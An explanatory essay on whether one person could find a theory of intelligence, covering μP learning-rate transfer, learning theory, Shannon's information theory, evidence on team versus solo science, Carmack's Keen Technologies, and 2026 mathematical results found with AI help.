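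The reason is that a unit adds up signals from all the units in the layer before it. Before training, the weights are random, so positive and negative contributions mostly cancel, and the total for *n* signals is about √*n* times the size of one. But training changes the weights in a coordinated way, so the effects of *n* changes add up to about *n* times the effect of one.

Suppose each signal has size 1 and one training step changes every weight by 0.001 in the direction that helps. In a network 256 units wide, the unit's total shifts by 0.256. In a network 4,096 units wide, it shifts by 4.096, which may wreck whatever the network was computing. Dividing the step size by 16 brings the shift back to 0.256. For Adam, a common training method that changes all weights by similar amounts, the rule for the weights between hidden layers is therefore:

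step size in the large network = step size in the small network × (small width / large width)

The input weights, which take in words, keep their old step size. They do not add up more signals in a wider network, so they would hardly learn with smaller steps. The output weights get smaller steps and also start at smaller values. The whole set of rules is called the maximal update parametrization, or μP.

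μP predicts that a setting tuned on a narrow network will also be close to the best for a wide one. In the image network, the best setting was the same at every width from 128 to 8,192. Yang and colleagues then tried a translation model with 40 million parameters. For the same amount of computation, they could test 5 settings on the full model or 64 on a version a quarter as wide. They repeated each search 25 times. The median translation score was 35.00 with direct tuning and 35.33 with settings carried over by μP. When they copied settings without μP, training broke down.

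The largest test used a version of GPT-3 with 6.7 billion parameters. Yang and colleagues tuned a model 168 times smaller, which cost 7% as much as training the large one. The table gives accuracy on LAMBADA, which asks for the last word of a passage, and HellaSwag, which asks how a description continues:

| Test | With μP | Original settings, retrained | Published GPT-3, same size | Published GPT-3, twice the size |
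|---|---|---|---|---|
| LAMBADA, no examples given | 73.5% | 70.8% | 70.3% | 72.5% |
| LAMBADA, several examples | 74.7% | 77.1% | 79.1% | 81.3% |
| HellaSwag, no examples given | 72.0% | 66.7% | 67.4% | 70.9% |
| HellaSwag, several examples | 72.4% | 66.4% | 67.3% | 71.3% |

Across the full set of tests, the μP model was about as good as the published model twice its size. But this comparison is weaker evidence for the rule than the translation experiment, because the models differed in other ways. The retrained model used a different form of attention by mistake, and the μP model trained with more precise arithmetic because its training had kept failing without it.

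Yang and colleagues also noted that their theory did not explain why, as models grow, the best settings stabilize so much sooner than performance. The small model has to be large enough for its best settings to match the large model's, yet it must still perform much worse, or nobody would need the large model.

### The rule works, but partly for another reason

μP assumes that the effects of weight changes keep adding up while the contributions of the weights themselves keep mostly cancelling. In *Weight Decay may matter more than μP for Learning Rate Transfer*, Kosson, Welborn and colleagues (2025) took measurements inside language models during training and found that this holds only briefly. Soon a given percentage change in the weights has about the same effect in wide and narrow networks, so a wide network no longer needs smaller changes.

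The rule keeps working because of weight decay, a standard step that shrinks every weight slightly at each update. Eventually the shrinking balances the growth caused by training, and the percentage change per step is then proportional to √(*ηλ*), where *λ* is the strength of the decay. If a network becomes 16 times as wide, μP divides *η* by 16, which by itself would make the percentage changes a quarter of the right size. Engineers had already found by experiment that settings carry over well only if they also multiply *λ* by 16, which cancels the reduction.

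For most of training, weight decay undoes μP's adjustment. Kosson and colleagues concluded that μP mainly provides a gentle start, and they got most of its benefit by raising the step size more gradually at the beginning. The prediction that settings carry over was right even though the explanation covered only the first part of training, much as Carnot's limit was right despite his mistaken idea of heat.

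The theory still lags behind the practice. According to *Learning Rate Transfer for Hybrid Transformer-SSM Architectures* (2026), the first formal proof that settings carry over across widths came in 2026 and covers only linear networks. In *GQA-μP*, Chickering, Wang and colleagues (2026) extended the rule to a newer form of attention and noted that the rule can be hard to derive for new designs. A stable setting also does not guarantee a better model. In *Scaling Laws for Behavioral Foundation Models over User Event Sequences* (2026), the best step size varied by a factor of two across four model sizes with μP and by a factor of five without it, but the models without μP had a lower loss at every size.

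### Has the theory changed how companies build models?

The theory has changed one part of how language models are trained. Kosson and colleagues list five groups that used versions of μP in language models with published recipes, including Cohere and the Falcon team. The leading companies disclose less. Meta used an internal method called MetaP for Llama 4, and xAI appears to have used μP for Grok-2, based on configuration files. OpenAI's GPT-4 report cites the μP paper, which some OpenAI staff helped write.

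*Quick paper review*, a critical post on the forum LessWrong, concludes from conversations with engineers that academic theories of this kind had not been useful for language models, with μP as the main exception. The reviewer adds that engineers could have found μP's scaling rules by experiment or from a toy model. That is true, and the short calculation above is such a model, but Yang and colleagues found the rules through years of work on infinitely wide networks. The reviewer has since become slightly more positive about that line of work.

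Simon and colleagues also credit theory with suggesting new training methods. Yet they list it as an open question why Adam and Muon, a newer method, beat simpler ones on language models. Theory has made large models cheaper to tune, but there is little sign that anyone used it to predict which abilities they would have.

### A theory of learning is not a theory of intelligence

If learning mechanics succeeded completely, a theorist could use a network's design, data, goal and training method to calculate how fast it would learn, how low its loss would go and roughly how its internal activity would be organized. The same theory would apply to a language model, a network that labels photographs and a network that memorizes random labels, because all three train in the same way. It would not have to explain why only the language model has general abilities.

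A theory of general intelligence would also have to cover people, and nobody knows whether brains learn by anything like gradient descent. AIXI, by contrast, defines an intelligent agent but doesn't explain how to train a network.

Kelly lists questions that a theory of intelligence should answer:

- What is the smallest thing that can produce intelligence?
- Do human and machine intelligence share a universal ingredient?
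- How could anyone measure intelligence?
- What is the formula for getting more of it?
- Is it one thing or several?

Learning mechanics helps a little with the question of how to get more, since theorists are trying to explain scaling laws. But those laws predict loss, and learning mechanics does not address the other questions. Companies already predict some results from fitted curves, so Kelly goes too far when he says that nobody can ever predict what AI will do without a theory. He is right, though, that these curves do not show how close a system is to the best possible. He would like to know whether language models achieve 1% or 90% of what their chips physically allow.

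The two kinds of theory could still overlap. The linear-network calculation predicts which patterns a network will learn and in what order. If theorists could do the same for a transformer trained on real text, and predict when it would begin to plan or check its own work, they would have explained where some general abilities come from.

### The wider search for a science of intelligence

Surya Ganguli, a physicist at Stanford, wants one science for brains and machines. *Toward a Science of Intelligence* (Ganguli, 2026) proposes using physics to analyse neural networks, learning from brains how to make AI more efficient, running brain-like algorithms on quantum hardware, and building computer models of brains ("digital twins") to test theories on.

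One of his examples from physics suggests why training rarely gets stuck in a bad solution, even though neural networks, unlike support vector machines, have no guarantee against it. Suppose the loss is level at some point, and each parameter is equally likely to lead up or down from there. With two parameters, the chance that both lead up, leaving training stuck, is 1 in 4. With 100 parameters, the chance that all lead up is about 1 in 10³⁰. The directions in a real network are not independent, but almost every level point in a large network should still have a way down, unless the loss is already near its minimum.

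Ganguli thinks brains show how much is missing. Language models train on about ten trillion words, which would take a person 240,000 years to read, while children learn to speak from a tiny fraction of that. A brain runs on 20 watts, and training a large model can take tens of megawatts, about a million times as much. The energy comparison is somewhat unfair, since a company trains a model once and can then run many copies. AI is also less robust. Changes to a picture that no person would notice can fool an image classifier.

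Ganguli borrows a test from Richard Feynman, who said that physicists understand a system if they can say something about the solutions to its equations without solving them. By that test, theorists understand a little about training, since they can predict where the curvature will settle without running the network. But Ganguli writes that if the goal is a working product, human understanding is "not strictly necessary (even if immensely helpful)", as long as people can check the result.

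A weekly seminar began at Berkeley in autumn 2026 on the premise that a new discipline, the Science of Intelligence, will emerge this century and reveal principles that govern both brains and machines. The listing for a September 2 talk by the cognitive scientist Steven Piantadosi, Bay Area Science's *One idea the science of intelligent systems needs* (2026), describes modern AI as a technology "without scientific foundation". A Harvard workshop that opened the same day, the Kempner Institute's *Learning Dynamics in Natural and Artificial Intelligence* (2026), also drew on evolution and inheritance to examine why animals learn more efficiently than machines.

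The Berkeley neuroscientist Jacob Yates, whom Kelly quotes, is helping to organize the new field. He sees hints of a theory in work that connects the physics of energy and noise with statistical inference. Such a theory might specify how much energy and data each unit of learning requires. Kelly expects the work to need engineers and theorists together, in a team of neurobiologists, physicists, mathematicians, computer scientists, philosophers and hardware experts, and to involve many foolish ideas. His forecast is not evidence that one person could not find the theory. Simon and colleagues also advise newcomers, "Don't try to do it alone."

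### Is what a network knows too detailed for a theory?

Kelly allows that there may be no general theory of intelligence to find. Lillicrap and Kording (2019) give a reason to take that possibility seriously in *What does it mean to understand a neural network?* A programmer can define a network in fewer than 100 lines of code that learns to recognize objects, but the trained network has millions of weights, and nobody can briefly explain how they are used to distinguish a cat from a dog.

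Noughts and crosses has 255,168 possible games, but a player who follows three rules never loses. People have written books about Go for centuries without finding a short set of rules for playing it well. Everyday knowledge is even harder to reduce to rules. Adults know that balloons are made of rubber or foil, that children and clowns often hold them, and that a famous song mentions red ones. No principle implies these facts, so a system that knows them has to store them.

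Some scientists hope to describe a brain or a network the way temperature and pressure describe a gas. Lillicrap and Kording think this comparison is misleading, because the atoms of a gas are interchangeable and soon lose any trace of their past, while each neuron may be unique and carry effects of experiences from years ago.

This is a strong argument that no short description can cover everything a trained network knows. But Lillicrap and Kording also say that the network's learning rules are compact, and they advise neuroscientists to ask how the brain learns to work instead of how it works. If intelligence is the ability to learn, as Wang and Chollet hold, then knowledge about balloons is a product of intelligence, and a theory of intelligence does not have to include it.

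The harder objection is that the learning rules may explain too little. They work only because real data have structure that networks can exploit, so a theory of learning may need a theory of data too. One commenter on *Quick paper review* argued that sophisticated theories of networks had failed to explain the leading models because the important complexity is in the data. The reviewer answered that the learner matters as well, since a rock learns nothing from any amount of data. Simon and colleagues think theories of both learning and data are necessary. *Thoughts on learning mechanics* says its writer has yet to see a satisfying theory of data.

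Such a theory might use the overall statistics of language to predict how fast a network's loss will fall, without listing the facts, much as an insurer can predict how many houses will burn down next year without knowing which ones. The exponents in a scaling law are a good test because they depend on the data, the design and the training method together. In 2026 Ganguli, Francesco Cagnetta and two others published a derivation of data scaling laws from the statistics of natural language. Simon and colleagues call this recent progress, but say that no framework can yet reliably predict the exponents across realistic settings.

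## Shannon, research teams and Keen Technologies: what one person can do

Claude Shannon was the sole author of the 1948 theory of communication that engineers still use. Engineers had by then been building telegraphs for a century and telephones for seventy years, and Shannon worked out the limits of every such machine. His work is the closest precedent for what a lone theorist of intelligence would have to do, although Simon and colleagues warn newcomers against working alone.

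### Shannon's theory of communication

Shannon was a 32-year-old mathematician at Bell Laboratories, the research arm of the American telephone company, when he published *A Mathematical Theory of Communication* (Shannon, 1948). The paper describes the basic problem of communication as reproducing at one place, exactly or approximately, a message selected at another. Shannon set meaning aside. An engineer needs to know only which messages a sender might choose and how likely each one is, because the equipment has to work for all of them.

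He measured a source of messages by how unpredictable it is:

*H* = −Σ *p* log₂ *p*

The *p* values are the probabilities of the possible symbols, and *H* is the smallest average number of bits per symbol needed to record the symbols. *H* is 1 bit per toss for a fair coin and 0.47 for a coin that lands heads 90% of the time, so a good enough code can record a thousand tosses of the second coin in about 470 bits. A language model's average loss is a version of the same quantity.

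Shannon then calculated how much a noisy line can carry. For the most common kind of random noise, the capacity in bits per second is:

*C* = *W* × log₂(1 + *S*/*N*)

*W* is the range of frequencies the line carries, in hertz, *S* is the power of the signal and *N* is the power of the noise. Suppose a telephone line carries a range of 3,000 hertz and the signal is 1,000 times as strong as the noise. Then:

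*C* = 3,000 × log₂(1,001) ≈ 3,000 × 9.97 ≈ 29,900 bits per second

No device can reliably send more than that over this line. Doubling the signal's power raises the limit by only about 10%, to 32,900. The modems that connected computers by telephone sent 300 bits per second in the 1960s and reached 33,600 in the 1990s, on lines slightly better than this one. Faster modems needed a line with a digital connection at one end.

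His most surprising result was about errors. Suppose a line flips 1% of the bits at random. Sending every bit three times and taking a majority vote cuts the error rate to 0.03%, but also cuts the speed to a third. Shannon proved that some code makes errors on this line as rare as anyone likes while sending nine bits of message for every ten bits transmitted. Engineers had generally assumed that getting rid of nearly all errors meant slowing almost to a stop.

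Shannon wrote that the basis for such a theory already existed in papers by Harry Nyquist and Ralph Hartley, both of Bell Laboratories. In the 1920s Nyquist had found that a line can carry at most 2*W* separate pulses a second, or 6,000 for this line. Hartley had proposed measuring information by the logarithm of the number of choices open to the sender, so a pulse with 32 possible heights carries 5 bits. Together these give 30,000 bits per second, almost exactly Shannon's answer. But Nyquist and Hartley had no theory of how many heights a receiver can tell apart through noise. In Shannon's formula that number is effectively √(1 + *S*/*N*), or about 31.6 here. Shannon also showed how much a sender can compress messages when some are more likely than others.

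Shannon's theory comes about as close as any modern theory to the strong form of the single-theorist claim. He stated the principles and worked out the main consequences himself. Other mathematicians later made his proofs more rigorous, and engineers still had a great deal to do. His proof that good codes exist shows that a code chosen at random is good on average, but not how to build a practical one. Practical codes that came close to his limit did not attract wide attention until 1993.

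Shannon was also less isolated than his sole authorship of a paper suggests. In Shannon and Weaver (1949), *Mathematical Theory of Communication*, the mathematician Warren Weaver reports that Shannon felt the subject owed much of its basic philosophy to Norbert Wiener, the source of Larson's defence of the individual scientist. Wiener in turn credited Shannon with developing the theory independently.

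Shannon's problem was unusually ready for one person to solve. Telephone engineers already knew what they wanted to improve and could measure it. Nyquist and Hartley had supplied much of the formula, and Shannon had spent part of the war studying secret codes, which raise many of the same questions. He also needed no expensive experiments.

Researchers have no agreed measure of intelligence, but the same was true of information before Shannon, so the lack of a measure doesn't by itself mean the problem isn't ready for a theory. A bigger difficulty is knowing what the theory can leave out. Shannon could ignore meaning because a telephone line carries meaningless messages as easily as meaningful ones. Hutter ignored computing time, which turned out to be one of the main things a theory of intelligence has to explain.

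Albert Einstein, the usual example of a lone genius, had more direct help with general relativity. In 1907 he realized that a falling person does not feel their own weight, which led him to treat gravity and acceleration as equivalent. But he did not know the mathematics of curved space until 1912, when his former classmate Marcel Grossmann showed him that mathematicians had already developed it. The version of the theory they published together in 1913 had the wrong equations. Einstein's friend Michele Besso helped him test it on Mercury's orbit, and it explained less than half of the known discrepancy. Einstein found the right equations in November 1915, while the mathematician David Hilbert was working on the same problem after hearing him lecture. Einstein supplied the decisive idea and most of the theory, so he fits the weak form better than the strong one.

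### Teams write most papers, including most famous ones

Shannon and Einstein may be exceptions. In 2007 Stefan Wuchty, Benjamin Jones and Brian Uzzi published a study of 19.9 million research papers and 2.1 million patents, counting any work with two or more authors as a team's. The average science or engineering paper had 1.9 authors in 1955 and 3.5 in 2000. Even in mathematics, where researchers rarely need a laboratory, the share of papers by teams rose from 19% to 57%.

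Team papers in science and engineering received 1.7 times as many citations as solo papers in 1955, and 2.1 times as many in 2000. In the 1950s, solo authors were more likely than teams to write the most heavily cited papers, but by the end of the study, a team paper in science and engineering was about six times as likely as a solo paper to receive at least 1,000 citations.

These numbers make it less likely that the next important theory will come from one person, but they are little evidence about who will have its central idea. A paper's authors can include people who ran the experiments or prepared the data, and one author may have had the idea alone. Jones's explanation for the trend is more worrying. Each generation has more to learn before it reaches the frontier, so researchers specialize and need one another. A theorist of intelligence might have to know computer science, neuroscience,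 statistics and physics.

Lingfei Wu, Dashun Wang and James Evans reported something more encouraging for individuals in 2019. They studied more than 65 million papers, patents and software projects and asked whether each one had replaced the work it built on. For papers, their measure was:

*D* = (*a* − *b*) / (*a* + *b* + *c*)

- *a* is the number of later papers that cite this paper but none of the works in its reference list.
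- *b* is the number that cite both.
- *c* is the number that cite works in its reference list but not the paper itself.

If *a* is 60 and the other two are 20 each, *D* is 0.4. A score near 1 suggests that researchers stopped needing the older work, and a score near −1 suggests that the paper developed what was already there. Wu and his colleagues found that solo authors were as likely as five-person teams to write a paper in the top 5% for citations, but 72% more likely to write one in the top 5% for disruption. The typical paper's disruption ranking fell by 70 percentiles as teams grew from one person to fifty. They also found this pattern when they compared papers by the same person in teams of different sizes.

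Later researchers found serious problems with the measure. If a database has lost a paper's reference list, *b* and *c* are both zero, and the paper gets the maximum score of 1. Vincent Holst and colleagues showed in 2024 that such records had produced much of a widely reported decline in disruptive science. These records would also inflate solo authors' scores if solo papers are more likely to lack reference lists.

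Longer reference lists can also lower the score. Suppose authors start citing more background, and 20 of the 60 papers in the example now also cite an older work, while another 60 cite only older works. The score falls from 0.4 to (40 − 40) / 160 = 0, though the original paper hasn't changed. When Alexander Petersen and colleagues accounted for this effect, they found a very small link between team size and disruption, which reversed for teams of eight or more. The safest conclusion is that individuals still produce some disruptive work, but the evidence that they are much better at it than teams has not held up well.

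### Discoveries that several people make separately

In 1922 the sociologists William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas listed 148 inventions and discoveries that two or more people had made independently. Robert Merton and Elinor Barber later studied 264 such cases, of which 179 involved two people, 51 involved three, and two involved nine. Merton also found that Lord Kelvin, who helped to correct Carnot's theory, had made at least 32 discoveries that others made too.

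Shannon's formula for capacity belongs on such a list. He noted in his paper that Wiener and two engineers, W. G. Tuller and H. Sullivan, had independently found similar formulas, but they had not found the rest of his theory. Historians often disagree about whether two people discovered the same thing. Thomas Kuhn counted twelve people who reached parts of the idea of energy conservation between about 1830 and 1850, and argued that they had not all said the same thing.

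Multiple discovery is better evidence that no *particular* individual is needed than that individuals don't matter. Suppose twenty people work separately on a problem and each has a 5% chance of solving it. The chance that at least one succeeds is 64%, and the chance that more than one does is 26%. Without any one of them, the chance that somebody succeeds falls only to 62%. But whoever succeeds has done it alone, so when two people make the same discovery separately, each is an example of what one person can do.

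AI companies now also make the same discovery at nearly the same time. On November 23, 2026, Anthropic released a proof that VP and VNP are different. Whether they differ is an algebraic relative of the P versus NP problem and had been an open question since the 1970s. OpenAI released its own proof later the same day. Aaronson (2026), in *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen*, wrote that the methods looked similar from what little he understood so far. The two models had presumably learned from much of the same mathematics, as Shannon and Wiener had.

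### Carmack's bet on a short program

John Carmack, the lead programmer of the games *Doom* and *Quake*, founded Keen Technologies to build AGI. In a 2022 interview on the Lex Fridman Podcast, he said that a single individual might have more leverage now than at any other time in history. He thought an AGI would probably take tens of thousands of lines of code, which "conceivably one individual could write", rather than the millions that a web browser or an operating system needs. He guessed that fewer than six key insights were missing and that each would fit on the back of an envelope. He also expected people to find in hindsight that the ideas had already appeared in old papers.

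Carmack put the chance of seeing "signs of life" by about 2030 at 55% or 60%. He meant a system that could learn the way a toddler with a learning disability does, for instance from a favourite television programme. He thought a large number of engineers and teachers could take over from there.

Carmack was probably right about the length of the code, because short programs already train language models. The researcher Andrej Karpathy's nanoGPT defines a network in about 300 lines and trains it with about 300 more. But it relies on a software library that many other people wrote, and it took four days on eight data-centre processors to match the smallest version of the 2019 model GPT-2.

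Carmack said that the whole program would fit on a thumb drive, but that a thief who stole it would still have to build the right data centre and provide a "life experience curriculum". He expected one human-level AGI system to need thousands of graphics processors at first and to cost perhaps $1,000 an hour. So the person who wrote the program might not be able to afford to test it. Gundlach and colleagues' results also suggest that a good idea may look unimpressive on a small budget.

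He is more optimistic about data. A year of sight at 30 frames a second comes to:

30 × 60 × 60 × 24 × 365 ≈ 946 million frames

Carmack rounds this to a billion frames and says that it also fits on a thumb drive. A one-terabyte drive has room for about 1,000 bytes per frame, roughly the quality of a poor video call. He argues that since a one-year-old is plainly conscious and intelligent, the right algorithm should not need the whole internet.

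The arithmetic is correct, but the baby starts with a brain shaped by evolution. The baby also chooses where to look and finds out what happens when it pushes something, and a machine learning from a recording can do neither. A one-year-old can't do most of what people want from an AGI, so a machine that learned as well as a baby would still need years of further experience or a faster substitute.

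Carmack has not worked as a lone theorist either. He began by reading a binder of papers that Ilya Sutskever, then at OpenAI, chose for him. He planned to fund his own research as a "Victorian gentleman scientist", but then took investors' money, partly because feeling responsible for it would make him work harder. Most of his work at the time was running the same experiment four times with different settings. In 2023 he told Dallas Innovates that he spent his days thinking up concepts, making theories and testing them, and that nobody knew the full path to artificial general intelligence.

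That same year he partnered with Richard Sutton, who later shared the 2024 Turing Award for his work on reinforcement learning. They aimed for a genuine AI prototype by 2030, according to *John Carmack & Rich Sutton Partner to Accelerate AGI Development*, published by Amii, the Alberta research institute that Sutton advises.

The main result Carmack presented in 2025 was a robot that plays a real Atari console using a camera and a mechanical joystick (Amii, *Keen Technologies Research Directions*, 2025). He argued that AI researchers had become too comfortable with simulations that pause until the program acts. In 2022 he had called working with physical objects in real time an enormous handicap and said he would almost write off anyone who made it central to their approach. He may have changed his mind, or he may regard the robot only as a useful test. A robot that learns old video games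 can still do far less than the toddler he described.

In July 2026 Sutton left Keen with a colleague, Khurram Javed, to found Oak Lab. Constantin (2026), in *Richard Sutton leaves Carmack to start his own AI lab*, quotes him as saying that deep learning needs "not more tweaks, but fundamentally new ideas and a thorough reworking". BetaKit's *AI pioneer Richard Sutton founds new research lab* (2026) reports that he still agreed with Keen that intelligence comes from experience while a system is running. He and Javed think the world is too big for any model to learn everything in advance, which is close to Wang's idea of insufficient knowledge. Their long-term goal is an agent with a trillion parameters that learns and plans on 20 watts, the power a brain uses.

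Carmack has until 2030, so it is too early to say he has failed. But Keen is now a weak test of what one person can do, because it has had investors, staff and Sutton, one of the most accomplished researchers in the field. Sutton left because he thought the necessary ideas were still missing. Companies with thousands of employees have built systems that do much of the remote office work Carmack wanted from an AGI, though not in the lifelong, childlike way he had in mind.

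### One person and an AI

A lone theorist can now get help from AI, which Shannon could not. On the day of the two VP and VNP proofs, Sanjeev Khanna, Aaron Putterman and Junkai Song posted *A Deterministic Linear Time Algorithm for Minimum Spanning Tree*. The problem is to find the cheapest way to connect a set of towns, given the price of every possible cable between them. For decades computer scientists had wanted a method that makes no random choices and whose running time grows only in proportion to the number of cables. Aaronson quotes the three researchers saying that the main ideas "were entirely generated by AI", a version of GPT-6.2 Astra, "with minimal human intellectual intervention". They then checked the proof and made it simpler and clearer.

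The model's ideas completed work that two people had begun, much as Shannon's completed the work of Nyquist and Hartley. In 2002 Seth Pettie and Vijaya Ramachandran published a method that is as fast as any possible method, up to a constant factor, but nobody knew how fast that was. According to *Lowerbound for Minimum Spanning Tree* (Zadeh, 2026), the new paper shows that a number of price comparisons proportional to the number of cables is enough. The 2002 result then turns this into a fast algorithm.

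Within four days, another researcher had shown that 944 comparisons per cable are always enough. Zadeh reduced this to fewer than 5.824 and proved that some networks need more than 1.641. He is the paper's only author and acknowledges using OpenAI's ChatGPT and Codex to develop the arguments, prepare the numerical checks and draft the text. By the usual count of authors, Wuchty and his colleagues would classify the paper as the work of one person.

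Researchers have not settled on a way to share the credit. *Flows in High Degree Places* (2026) credits Claude Opus 5.5 with discovering an initial algorithm and another of the results, both of which the authors simplified. *Constant-Round Massively Parallel Algorithms for Approximate MSTs in Metric Spaces* says that its authors developed the ideas themselves "through discussions with ChatGPT-6 Astra". In a post of November 25, 2026, Aaronson attributes the proof of the Riemann hypothesis to "Alpöge/Anthropic", a person and a company.

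Whether a theory of intelligence found this way would be one theorist's depends on whether that means working without human colleagues or having the decisive idea. A person without human colleagues is now more likely to produce the theory, because a model can supply the neuroscience or mathematics that the person never learned, which eases the problem Jones identified. But Khanna, Putterman and Song's own account is evidence against crediting the person with the decisive idea, since a human colleague who had supplied all the main ideas would be the principal author. The same models are also available to everyone else, so a lone theorist who succeeds with one may find that several other people have done so at about the same time.

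The spanning tree problem was easier to give to a machine than the problem of intelligence would be, because computer scientists had stated it exactly and anyone with enough training could check the answer. Nobody has stated the problem of intelligence that precisely. Much of Shannon's achievement was deciding what to measure and what to ignore. A person who did the same for intelligence, then had a model work out the mathematics, would have a strong claim to the decisive idea, but a person who only asked a model for a theory of intelligence would not.

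That person would also have to understand the answer. In October 2026 OpenAI released 372 mathematical results at once, and Aaronson (2026), in *The Mathocalypse*, wrote the next day that people seemed to have understood almost none of the proofs so far. His wife, the complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, had spent years working toward one of them, and she said it read like something by a person on psychedelics. A computer can check such a proof line by line, but it can't check in the same way whether a theory of intelligence is true of people and machines. Somebody would have to work out the theory's predictions and test them, which would require understanding at least part of the theory.
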